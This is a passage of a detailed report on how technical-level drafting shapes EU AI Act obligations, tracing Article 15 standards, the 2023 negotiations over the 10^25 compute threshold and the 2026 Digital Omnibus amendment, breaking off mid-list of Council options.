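# How technical-level drafting decides the content of EU obligations on AI safety

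## How EU rules on AI get their detailed content

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then negotiated a common text, and the EU published it in its Official Journal in July 2024. The Act states many of its duties in only a sentence or two. Companies have to consult technical standards, later Commission acts, codes of practice and official guidelines to learn what those duties mean in practice.

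EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, outlines the Act's two sets of rules, one for AI systems and one for general-purpose AI models. The rules for systems depend on risk. The Act bans a few practices, attaches transparency duties to some systems and leaves most systems alone. The heaviest of these requirements apply to systems classed as high-risk. Broadly, a system is high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, or if it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must meet Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, are covered by Chapter V, which Parliament and Council added during the negotiations.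 The most capable models can pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm, and their providers have further duties under Article 55. The AI Office, a Commission department, supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Chapter V has applied since August 2025. An amendment delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

Negotiators' staff, Commission officials, national civil servants and appointed experts draft most of this material. They are the technical level, as distinct from the elected politicians, ministers and ambassadors who approve texts. The claim tested here has two parts. The first is that the technical level makes substantive choices, meaning that its drafting changes what developers must do, or which developers must do it, rather than only putting political decisions into legal language. The second is that politicians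 and the public do not see those choices in time to change them. Either part could be true without the other, since the technical level could make substantive choices in public or only minor ones in private.

### From the proposal to the published article

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must ensure the software is accurate and robust under Article 15, because hiring is on the list of sensitive uses. Accuracy is how well a system does its job, and robustness is how well it copes with errors, faults and unexpected conditions.

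Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. Its officials draft the text, the commissioners adopt it together, and the Commission publishes it. The 2021 proposal already contained an Article 15.

In the Council, civil servants from the member states then reviewed the proposal in a working party. The government holding the Council's six-month presidency chaired the working party and redrafted the text during the talks. The presidency's version of Articles 8 to 15, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), was marked LIMITE, which restricts a document to internal use. Such drafts go to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, and then to ministers, who adopted the Council's position unanimously in December 2022. In Parliament's committees, a lead member, the rapporteur, steers a text with "shadow" rapporteurs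 from the other political groups. The full Parliament confirmed its position in June 2023.

The two institutions now had to agree on identical wording. For most laws they do this in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between delegations from Parliament, Council and Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. Del Monte's *Understanding trilogue* reports that the institutions held 973 of them between 2019 and 2024 and used them for 297 of the 415 laws they dealt with. The rapporteur leads Parliament's side, and the Council presidency negotiates for the governments.

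Much of the line-by-line work happens in technical meetings, where staff of the Commission, Parliament and Council prepare a trilogue or complete what it left open. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and Council negotiators hold more technical meetings* (2023) listed nine such meetings in the four weeks before the trilogue of 6 December 2023. The staff work from a four-column document, which has one column for each institution's text and a fourth for the emerging compromise.

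In the July 2023 table for the AI Act, the Council of the EU (2023) used colours to show how far negotiations on each row had got. Green meant that the two sides had provisionally agreed the row "at the technical level", and yellow meant that Parliament still had to make final checks. Articles 40 to 50, except Article 47, were marked green or yellow. They cover standards and conformity assessment, so staff had largely settled who would later fill in the Act's details before the politicians took up the text. After the trilogue of 18 July, technical meetings prepared Articles 8 to 12 "for confirmation at political level" (Council of the EU, 2023). Article 15 was not among them, but it falls within Articles 1 to 55a, the range from which the Council of the EU (2023) submitted the provisionally agreed articles for confirmation before the December trilogue.

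These staff worked within political limits, even though "confirmation" may have been a formality. Ministers and Parliament had already voted on the positions they were reconciling, and the presidency judged that the green and yellow rows stayed within the Council's position, according to a revised version of the July table (Council of the EU, 2023). The colours do not indicate how many of those rows a politician had read.

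Negotiators appear to have added the paragraph on benchmarks in Article 15 to the Commission's text. Algolia's *Article 15*, a copy with the numbering from before publication, labels that paragraph "1a", as if it had been inserted after paragraph 1. The numbering does not show whether a politician or a staff member thought of the addition. The paragraph requires the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but not to set any.

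Once negotiators have a deal, Parliament's committee approves or rejects it in a single vote, and then the full Parliament and the Council vote. Members can still propose amendments in plenary, but any that passed would reopen the talks with the Council. The EU's General Court observed in 2018 that Parliament and the Council mostly adopt trilogue agreements without substantial amendment.

Outsiders can see the beginning and end of this process more easily than the middle. Parliament publishes its negotiating mandates and the names of its main negotiators, but the institutions do not routinely publish the four-column document during the talks. In the same 2018 judgment, *De Capitani v European Parliament*, the court held that Parliament may refuse requests for this document only case by case and must give reasons. Del Monte notes that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about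 EU bodies, has since found that the Council and the Commission still apply the exceptions to public access too broadly. Leaks make some of the material public. The news outlet Table.Media put the revised July 2023 table online during the negotiations.

### From the article to the standard

The current text of *Article 15*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the applicant-ranking company's system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout its life and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The company must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no threshold and specifies no test, so it gives the company little guidance on how to comply.

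Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to give technical detail to a law, are meant to supply the detailed content of EU rules on AI. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, to write the standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does the drafting.

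The standardisation request is itself detailed rule-writing. Commission officials draft it, a committee of member-state representatives gives an opinion, and the Commission adopts and publishes it. The current version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness as separate items. It defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, which is broader than statistical accuracy. Under the standard, providers are to select, declare and measure their own metrics and levels, taking account of the risks. The Commission gave almost no guidance on robustness beyond an instruction to cover everything in Article 15(4). It defined "state of the art" for all ten subjects as accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include research still at the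 experimental stage. The standards therefore do not have to include a safety technique that exists only in recent papers.

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers but do not draft or vote. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment and the national bodies vote. A formal vote normally follows, but CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards by skipping this vote if the enquiry goes well. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and its own request, and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Working documents stay inside the committee, but the Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing cited standards, which form part of EU law.

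Drafting on accuracy and robustness is still at an early stage. DIN, the German standards body, first registered a joint draft in May 2025. Its *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists accuracy as a separate project, begun on 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same start date for robustness. In *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an undated appeal on StandICT.eu, a site that supports European standards work, a member of the drafting effort wrote that "we are urgently looking for experts" on these two subjects. A handful of specialists who answer such an appeal could strongly influence what Article 15 comes to mean.

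Harmonised standards are voluntary, but they are attractive because they bring a presumption of conformity. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. As the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on AI standards, this moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the system does not conform. If the applicant-ranking company follows such a standard, it can point to the clauses it followed. Otherwise it has to make its own case that its error rate is "appropriate", and an inspector may disagree.

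For some systems, the standard also changes the procedure. A provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it. Article 43 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) allows a provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as remote facial recognition, to assess the system itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it must bring in an outside assessor. A company can lawfully choose not to follow the standards, but this costs more and carries more legal risk, and most companies have little reason to do so.

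Politicians have some control over the result, though they cannot rewrite a standard themselves. A member state or Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the Commission can add by itself

If the standard does not arrive, the Commission can write and adopt its own technical specifications, called common specifications. *Article 41*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows this only if the Commission has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, paid too little regard to fundamental rights or departed from the request. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard but constrain providers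 more, because a company that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard, the parts of the common specifications that overlap with it lapse.

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, so the condition about lateness is easy to meet. But in its reply to an Ombudsman inquiry in February 2026, the European Commission wrote that it was not planning common specifications at that stage and might issue guidance instead.

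The Commission adopts common specifications through implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law. The other main type of Commission act is the delegated act, which supplements or amends non-essential parts of the law. The practical difference between them is who can block each one.

A committee of member-state officials votes on most implementing acts. A qualified majority against a draft (at least 55% of member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population) blocks it unless the Commission wins an appeal to a more senior committee. Parliament can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but the Commission only has to review the draft and may then adopt it unchanged. The main check on implementing acts therefore comes from civil servants, who are part of the technical level.

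Parliament and the Council can each reject a delegated act as a whole, but neither can amend it. Under the AI Act, they have three months to object, which either can extend by another three, and the delegated act takes effect if neither objects in time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

Delegated acts can now affect Article 15 as well. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that also delayed the high-risk rules, allows the Commission to use them to limit particular high-risk requirements for products whose own safety law gives equivalent protection. For AI in machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) provides for delegated acts that bring the high-risk requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

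Guidelines are the Commission's published interpretation of a law. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write them on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, among other things. Officials draft the guidelines and the Commission adopts them. Neither Parliament nor the Council can veto them. They do not bind courts, but an inspector who has to judge whether an accuracy level is "appropriate" will probably consult them first.

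In the last stage, enforcement, national market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation, order corrections and take a system off the market. The European Parliament and Council of the EU set the maximum fine for breaches of a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. If a provider contests the decision, judges interpret Article 15, and the Court of Justice has final authority over its meaning. Until courts rule on such a case, what "appropriate" means in practice depends on the standard, the guidelines and the inspectors.

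### Four questions for every case

Eight cases put the claim to the test, five from the AI Act and three from other EU regulation. Each has to answer the same questions:

1. Who wrote the text?
2. What substantive choice did it make?
3. Who could see it at the time?
4. Who could reverse it?

Commission officials wrote the definition of accuracy in the 2025 request, a small example of technical drafting that affects substance. A tool can score well on a statistical measure and still do its job badly, and the wider definition requires the standard to address that. Before adopting the request, the Commission consulted the standards bodies, EU-funded stakeholder organisations and a board of member-state representatives. Insiders could therefore learn of the definition in advance, but a member of Parliament would have had to look for it. The member states' committee could have opposed the request,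 CEN and CENELEC could have declined it, and the Commission can still amend it.

The answer to the fourth question is the easiest to overstate, because Parliament and the Council can in principle undo any of these texts by passing a new law. They can do so only if the Commission proposes one and both agree on it. The answer in each case depends on whether somebody with the power to reverse a choice knew about it, had time to act, and could reject it without also rejecting everything attached to it.

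## The 2023 negotiations on the AI Act and the compute threshold

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the AI Act in five political trilogues between 14 June and 8 December 2023, with many technical meetings in between. The talks produced a compute threshold that largely determines which developers have the heaviest duties for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk class, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have decimals. Eight days before the last trilogue began, the Council presidency sent ambassadors a draft that still set the threshold at 10^26, ten times as high.

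### What staff had settled by late November

At the first trilogue, the politicians gave the technical level "a broad mandate to work on the entire proposal", according to note 15688/23, which the presidency of the Council of the EU sent to Coreper on 24 November. At the trilogues in July and early October, the politicians endorsed the less controversial parts. They kept the disputed subjects for themselves, and in early October they failed to agree on the law's scope or its list of high-risk uses.

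Most of the law was less controversial. The Commission's proposal had 85 articles, not counting those that Parliament and the Council wanted to add. By November the negotiators had provisionally agreed on 65 of them: Articles 8 to 12, 11 of Articles 16 to 27, 24 of Articles 30 to 55, and 25 of Articles 60 to 85. Some of the 65 still contained brackets or awaited final checks.

In technical meetings, negotiators then went through all the outstanding articles and sorted the rows of the four-column document by colour. Politicians were to confirm the green rows on 6 December and decide the red ones. The note lists twelve political topics and explains six, leaving the rest for separate notes. The six it explains involve red rows in 14 articles, three of which are new. Because the colours apply to rows rather than whole articles, an article can be in more than one group. Articles 51, 61, 63, 70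 and 83 were among the 65 articles but still had red rows, all because of exceptions for law enforcement.

Only six of the 20 outstanding articles are among the 14. Four more, Articles 56 to 59, deal with governance, one of the topics left for later. The note contained no political question for the ambassadors on the remaining ten, which include Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, although the table still had a red row in Article 1.

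Counting articles exaggerates how much the staff decided, because the red rows included the bans on certain AI practices, police use of facial recognition and the national security exemption. The ambassadors received an explanation and a direct question on each of the six topics. For example, Parliament wanted some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the presidency asked whether governments could accept a "light version". The presidency's staff probably drafted the compromise, the explanation and the question, but a government that disliked the compromise could say so before the trilogue.

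Members' advisers did much of the detailed work on Parliament's side. *Inside the EU AI Act negotiations*, a podcast from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, identifies Laura Caroli as lead technical negotiator for Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs. Kai Zenner headed the office of Axel Voss, a German member. Mangin's *More and more technical meetings to try to make progress* reports that in October 2023, with seven technical meetings planned in under three weeks, Zenner wrote that there was "no reason to rush into a political agreement" before the technical details were clear. In Transcend's *4 things to watch for with the EU AI Act's implementation*, Zenner later described technical advances, disputes in Parliament and time pressure as "almost a toxic combination", and said that very often "we didn't really have time to further discuss or improve things". On this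 account, some of the Act's vagueness came from haste rather than choice.

### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission wrote its 2021 proposal with narrow AI in mind, such as software that classifies images. It required suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate with the companies that built systems on them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Slovenian presidency excluded general-purpose AI from the text, and that the French presidency, which followed it, added a new title on the subject. Under the Czech presidency, in December 2022, ministers extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to a later implementing act. According to Kutterer, this avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging. A provider could escape the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its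 usage policy.

In the Council's 2022 text, ministers handed a substantive choice to Commission officials and a committee of national civil servants because they could not easily agree on it themselves. This complicates the claim that the technical level takes such choices away from politicians. A year later, the rapporteur, Benifei, similarly suggested leaving some details out of the law for the AI Office to develop, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

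Parliament's text of June 2023 put duties on model developers into the law itself. Developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, would have to identify and reduce the foreseeable risks their models posed to people's health, safety and rights, and to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. They would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove.

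Kutterer writes that the compute threshold entered the debate late. By October 2023 companies knew enough about it to lobby against it. Google (2023) told negotiators that thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers were unsuitable, and asked them to reject a planned tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". In early November the Spanish presidency circulated draft duties for "high-impact" models. The offices of Benifei and the other rapporteur, Dragoș Tudorache, responded with four criteria containing firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*.

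The talks then broke down. On 9 November, in the Council working party that handled the Act, governments objected to any regulation of foundation models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?* (2023). At a technical meeting of staff the next day, Parliament's representatives walked out together because the presidency had no clear mandate, Table.Media reported. Zenner was among them, and told IAPP that he would then have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

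France and Germany led the opposition, and Italy joined them. They feared for European start-ups such as the French company Mistral. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, said in an interview for *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023) that Mistral had shaped the French position through a co-founder, a former state secretary with direct access to President Macron. In a joint paper, the three governments asked for codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war".

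On this subject, governments were watching the staff closely and could stop them. The Commission tried to break the deadlock on 19 November with a compromise that kept stricter treatment for the most powerful models but relied on codes of practice. Eight days later another technical meeting ended without progress. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that the presidency would not go beyond codes of conduct, while Parliament wanted binding rules on evaluation, testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk.

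### From two thresholds to one

On 28 November, the day after that meeting, the presidency sent Coreper a compromise prepared at technical level. The Council of the EU issued it as note 16097/23, and ambassadors were due to discuss it on 1 December. Under the compromise, a model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and to have a significant impact on the EU market if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

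An ambassador could easily have missed both figures. The covering note mentioned the proposal's "two quantitative thresholds" and what they measured, but the values appeared only in an annex. In the note, governments were asked whether they could accept the proposal as a whole, and then about energy consumption and open-source models, but not whether 10^26 was the right level.

By 6 December the text had changed. A leaked draft of that date, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), differs from the presidency's version in several ways:

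| | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations |
| 10,000 business users | A second presumption | One criterion in an annex |
| How the Commission updates thresholds | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |
| Who must evaluate their models | All providers of general-purpose models | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
| Duty to do adversarial testing | None | Providers of models with systemic risk |

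An annex to the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model as posing systemic risk by individual decision, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex allows the Commission to designate a model below the compute threshold. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

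The edits changed which companies had to do safety work, and how much. Lowering the compute figure brought in more models. Removing the second presumption released models that were popular with businesses but had needed less compute, at least if either ground was enough on its own, as the later draft made explicit. Belonging to the class also mattered more, because developers outside it no longer had a general duty to evaluate their models.

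Politicians did negotiate the chapter on general-purpose models. Their talks began on 6 December and ran for 22 hours, and they had provisional terms on these models by early on 7 December, according to IAPP (2023). The compute threshold became public that day, before the trilogue had finished, when Euractiv reported on a compromise document it had seen. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) summarises that report.

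### What the threshold measures

The threshold is a total for the whole of training, not a speed. A common rule of thumb estimates it as:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

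Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25, which is above it. Under the figure in the November draft, the compute presumption would not have applied to the larger model either. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses 10^25 at about 111 billion parameters and 10^26 at about 1.1 trillion.

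Data matters as much as size in this formula. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the line if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. (A separate and much lower compute figure, which the Commission later set in guidelines, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all.)

Compute is only a rough indicator of what a model can do. Kutterer pointed out that smaller models with more and better training data could already outperform larger ones, and expected the threshold to "decay over time". Capable models would then fall below it. But developers also use more compute for training each year, so more models exceed the threshold, including some no longer near the frontier.

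Experts disagreed about the level of the threshold. In December 2023, the day after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) called 10^25 too high, because only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expected it to prove too low. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he guessed that Mistral's latest model had cost more than $10 million to train, and predicted that as the market developed, the EU would have to regulate far more companies than the drafters had expected. Clark's prediction has held up better. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass the threshold by April 2026.

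### Who chose 10^25

The surviving documents indicate that staff of the three institutions changed the figure at some point between 28 November and 6 December, while they were exchanging drafts. The leaked draft marks its changes in bold against "Commission compromise proposal v2", so it builds on a text that Commission officials had written. Kutterer also reports that an unpublished Commission proposal guided the agreement. The Commission is therefore a likely author of the structure, but this evidence does not show that it proposed the lower number.

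The origin of the higher figure, 10^26, is clearer. A prominent July 2023 paper on regulating frontier models gave it as an example of a simple threshold, and the US executive order on AI used the same figure that October. Kutterer reports that the trilogue negotiators discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26, but the leaked draft gives no reason for choosing 10^25.

Parliament may have asked for the lower figure. Its negotiators wanted binding rules for the most powerful models, and a compute presumption set at 10^26 would probably have covered no model on the market in December 2023, whereas 10^25 covered at least GPT-4. This is an inference from what each side wanted, and no document confirms it. A politician could have demanded the change, or accepted a staff member's suggestion without much thought.

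The case therefore supports the first part of the claim better than the second. The staff's draft contained a substantive choice, and the ambassadors' covering note did not mention the figure. But the politicians had the text during the trilogue, and it dealt with the subject that had nearly ended the talks a month earlier, so at least one of them probably noticed the figure.

### The weeks after the deal

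The politicians announced a deal late on 8 December, but Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* pointed out that it did not include a definitive legal text. Bertuzzi told Hendrix that for some articles "there isn't even an agreed text yet", and that political points could still change during the technical work. Staff met on 12 December for the first of 11 scheduled technical meetings. According to IAPP, they still had to settle details on foundation models and on the legal basis for governments' use of biometric surveillance.

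Biometric surveillance shows how much such details can matter. Parliament wanted the police to need a judge's permission before using AI to identify people in recorded video. The Council wanted only to class such systems as high-risk. Early reports of the compromise suggested that police could search for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, but Henning noted in *The Member States' Wish List* that the exact meaning remained open. Experts from the three institutions would write the decisive drafts, and how they defined a "serious" crime, or the point at which somebody becomes a suspect, would determine how often the police could use the technology.

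Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, took part in the negotiations as one of Parliament's shadow rapporteurs. Table.Media reported on 12 January 2024 that Hahn found it "unspeakable" how the text on biometric recognition in public spaces had departed from the trilogue agreement on crucial points, and blamed the Spanish presidency. If Hahn was right, staff drafting the text changed a political decision after politicians had made it. Hahn was unhappy with the compromise and so had a motive to make the accusation, but outsiders had little to check it against because the deal had no complete text.

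Other accounts describe a much quieter period. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* cites a source who said there were few last-minute changes. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that the operative parts of the text were locked after the deal, and that governments tried to influence the preamble instead, with limited success. These accounts do not necessarily contradict Hahn. The source was speaking around the time of the ambassadors' vote in February, while Hahn was complaining about drafts from December and early January.

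For general-purpose models, the draft of 6 December can be compared directly with the text that leaked in January, which White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024) summarises. The compute presumption is the same in both, as is the two-week deadline for telling the Commission that a model has met it, and the definition of a general-purpose model is nearly identical. But the December draft also required providers of models with systemic risk to track and report energy consumption, a duty Hacker still listed on 9 December. That duty is missing from White & Case's summary and from Article 55 as published, although developers must still record energy use in their technical documentation. The report of few changes looks broadly right for this chapter.

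Few people had time to make such comparisons. The text leaked on 22 January as an 892-page table, followed by a 258-page consolidated version. The Belgian presidency, which had taken over that month, formally presented the final version at a technical meeting two days later. Most governments kept their reservations because they had not had time to analyse it fully. Ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February, nine days after the presentation. Bertuzzi writes that the presidency offered them a "take-it-or-leave-it" choice and kept the timetable tight, partly to limit last-minute lobbying.

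France tried to reopen the deal but failed, because rejecting the rules on models would have meant rejecting the whole Act. According to Agence Europe, it did obtain a promise that the Commission would regularly update the systemic-risk threshold. The wording on updates also became firmer at some point after 6 December. The December draft only empowered the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, whereas the published Article 51 says it "shall" do so "when necessary". The Commission still decides when an update is necessary. In April 2026, experts and governments were asking for an update, but Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to one.

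## The 2026 amendment of the AI Act

Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the rules for high-risk systems and changes some of their content. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Many of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the negotiators had to finish before then. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July 2026. The EU published it in the Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

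Council documents of 17 April, 30 April and 13 May 2026 contain successive drafts of the amendment, so a reader can often follow a single sentence from one draft to the next. The record from 2023 is poorer, and the surviving documents do not show who changed the compute threshold or why.

### Five topics for the politicians

Ambassadors in Coreper agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 13 March, and Parliament confirmed its own in plenary on 25 March. At the first trilogue, a day later, the politicians outlined their priorities and gave the technical level "a broad mandate to work on the entire proposal", the same formula as in 2023. Three weeks of technical meetings followed. By 17 April staff had agreed most of the proposal, the presidency of the Council of the EU told ambassadors, and five topics remained for the trilogue on 28 April:

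| Topic | Positions in April | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Both sides wanted a narrow ban but had not settled its wording | Ban applies from 2 December 2026 |
| AI in products that EU safety laws cover | Parliament wanted these products to leave the Act's direct requirements, and the Council did not | Machinery leaves, other products stay |
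| Supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model | Council: AI Office only. Parliament: national authorities could step in | AI Office only, with exceptions |
| Deadline for generative systems already on the market to mark their output as AI-generated | Council: 2 February 2027. Parliament: 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for each member state to open a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new AI systems | Council: 2 December 2027. Parliament: earlier | 2 August 2027 |

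Politicians could settle the last two topics by agreeing on a date. The other three needed careful drafting, and their wording could change what companies had to do, even though politicians had reserved these topics for themselves.

The ban on sexual images is an example. It covers general image generators as well as "nudification" apps, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the provider lacks proper safeguards. Parliament's mandate exempted companies with "effective" safety measures, and the Council of the EU also used that word in its mandate. The compromise that the Council sent to ambassadors on 30 April required "reasonable and adequate" measures instead, and the final law keeps those words. According to a recital, one of the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or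 sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images.

Developers therefore have to meet a test that was in neither institution's mandate and is probably easier to pass. The drafts do not show who suggested it. But the ambassadors had the full wording, and the presidency asked them directly whether they could accept it.

### What staff had already agreed

The note of 17 April came with a four-column document in which green rows were provisionally agreed and yellow rows still needed final wording. Several of these rows dealt with substantive questions outside the five political topics.

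One was AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way. The 2024 Act required every company that provides or uses AI systems to ensure that its staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Commission proposed to drop this duty. It and the member states would encourage companies instead, and the Council kept that approach in its mandate. Parliament wanted to keep a weaker duty on companies, and staff adopted its approach in a green row. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

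Staff also kept a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to remove. A system with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, can escape the high-risk class if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, but the provider must register it in an EU database. The Commission's proposal would only have required the provider to document its assessment and show it to authorities on request, so an authority would have had to suspect a system before it could ask about it. Parliament rejected the change, and staff agreed to keep the duty. The final law only reduces the amount of information that providers must enter.

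A third point concerned the use of sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose. The Omnibus extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to companies that use AI systems. The Commission's text allowed the processing where it was "necessary and proportionate", Parliament's where it was "necessary", and the Council's where it was "strictly necessary". Staff chose "strictly necessary", so a company has to make a stronger case for using the data.

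The change that matters most for general-purpose models was in a yellow row. Parliament wanted to require developers of these models to cooperate closely with companies whose high-risk systems contained them, including by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving reasonable technical access for testing. The staff's draft applied a similar duty only to a company whose AI system someone else had turned into a high-risk one, and so does the final law.

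Model developers still have some obligations. Chapter V already requires them to give documentation to companies that build on their models. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also included suppliers of AI models in a separate rule that requires the supplier and the builder of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. Breaking that rule can now lead to a fine. But a small company that wants to test the model inside its hiring software has to negotiate access with a much larger supplier, whereas Parliament's text would have given it a right to reasonable access.

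None of these four points appeared in the covering note. The presidency described the five political topics at length and then asked ambassadors to confirm all the green rows together. The note was dated Friday 17 April, the ambassadors met on Wednesday 22 April, and the document ran to more than 130 pages. The presidency also told them that the green rows fell within the Council's mandate. That was a generous reading for the AI literacy row, which restored a duty on companies that the mandate had left out.

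A government that cared about one of these subjects could still have found it in the table and refused to confirm the row. On AI literacy, registration and sensitive data, staff also chose among positions that ministers' representatives or members of Parliament had already approved. The document was for internal use only, but Table.Media published a leaked copy.

### Whether product laws should leave the Act

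The hardest dispute was about AI in products. Annex I of the AI Act divides EU product laws into two groups. Section A contained twelve laws, including those on toys, lifts, medical devices and machinery. High-risk AI systems in these products must meet the Act's requirements directly. Very little of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft. The Commission is instead supposed to add similar requirements to each sector's own rules.

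Suppose a high-risk AI system stops an industrial saw when a hand comes too close to the blade. Under Section A, its provider must meet Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, including the requirements on accuracy and robustness. Under Section B, the provider must meet only the requirements of machinery law, which depend on what the Commission has added to it.

Parliament wanted to move all twelve laws to Section B. In its note of 17 April, the presidency replied that there was "no support in the Council" for such a radical change, which would leave whole sectors "largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future. It proposed a package of smaller changes and gave ambassadors four options for going further. The most far-reaching option would also have moved some of the laws, "for example the Machinery Regulation". At the ambassadors' meeting on 22 April, the presidency noted "near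 unanimous opposition" to moving all or some of the laws, but the ambassadors let the presidency offer other concessions.

At the trilogue on 28 April, the presidency presented an enlarged package with six parts:

- The Commission could limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law already gave equivalent protection.
- The Commission would have to publish guidelines on combining the procedures of the AI Act and product laws.
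- Providers would not have to identify risks that their system's intended purpose manifestly did not pose.
- Manufacturers would keep their existing choice of conformity assessment procedure.
- The Commission would ask the standards bodies for standards that helped companies comply with both sets of rules.
- Fewer AI systems would count as safety components, and so fewer would be high-risk.

According to the presidency's account, Parliament seemed for "a brief moment" to be on the verge of accepting. It then decided that the package was not sufficient and asked for another trilogue. Two days later the Council of the EU asked ambassadors to choose from a new set of options, again labelled A to D:

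- **Option A:** the six-part package with no additions.
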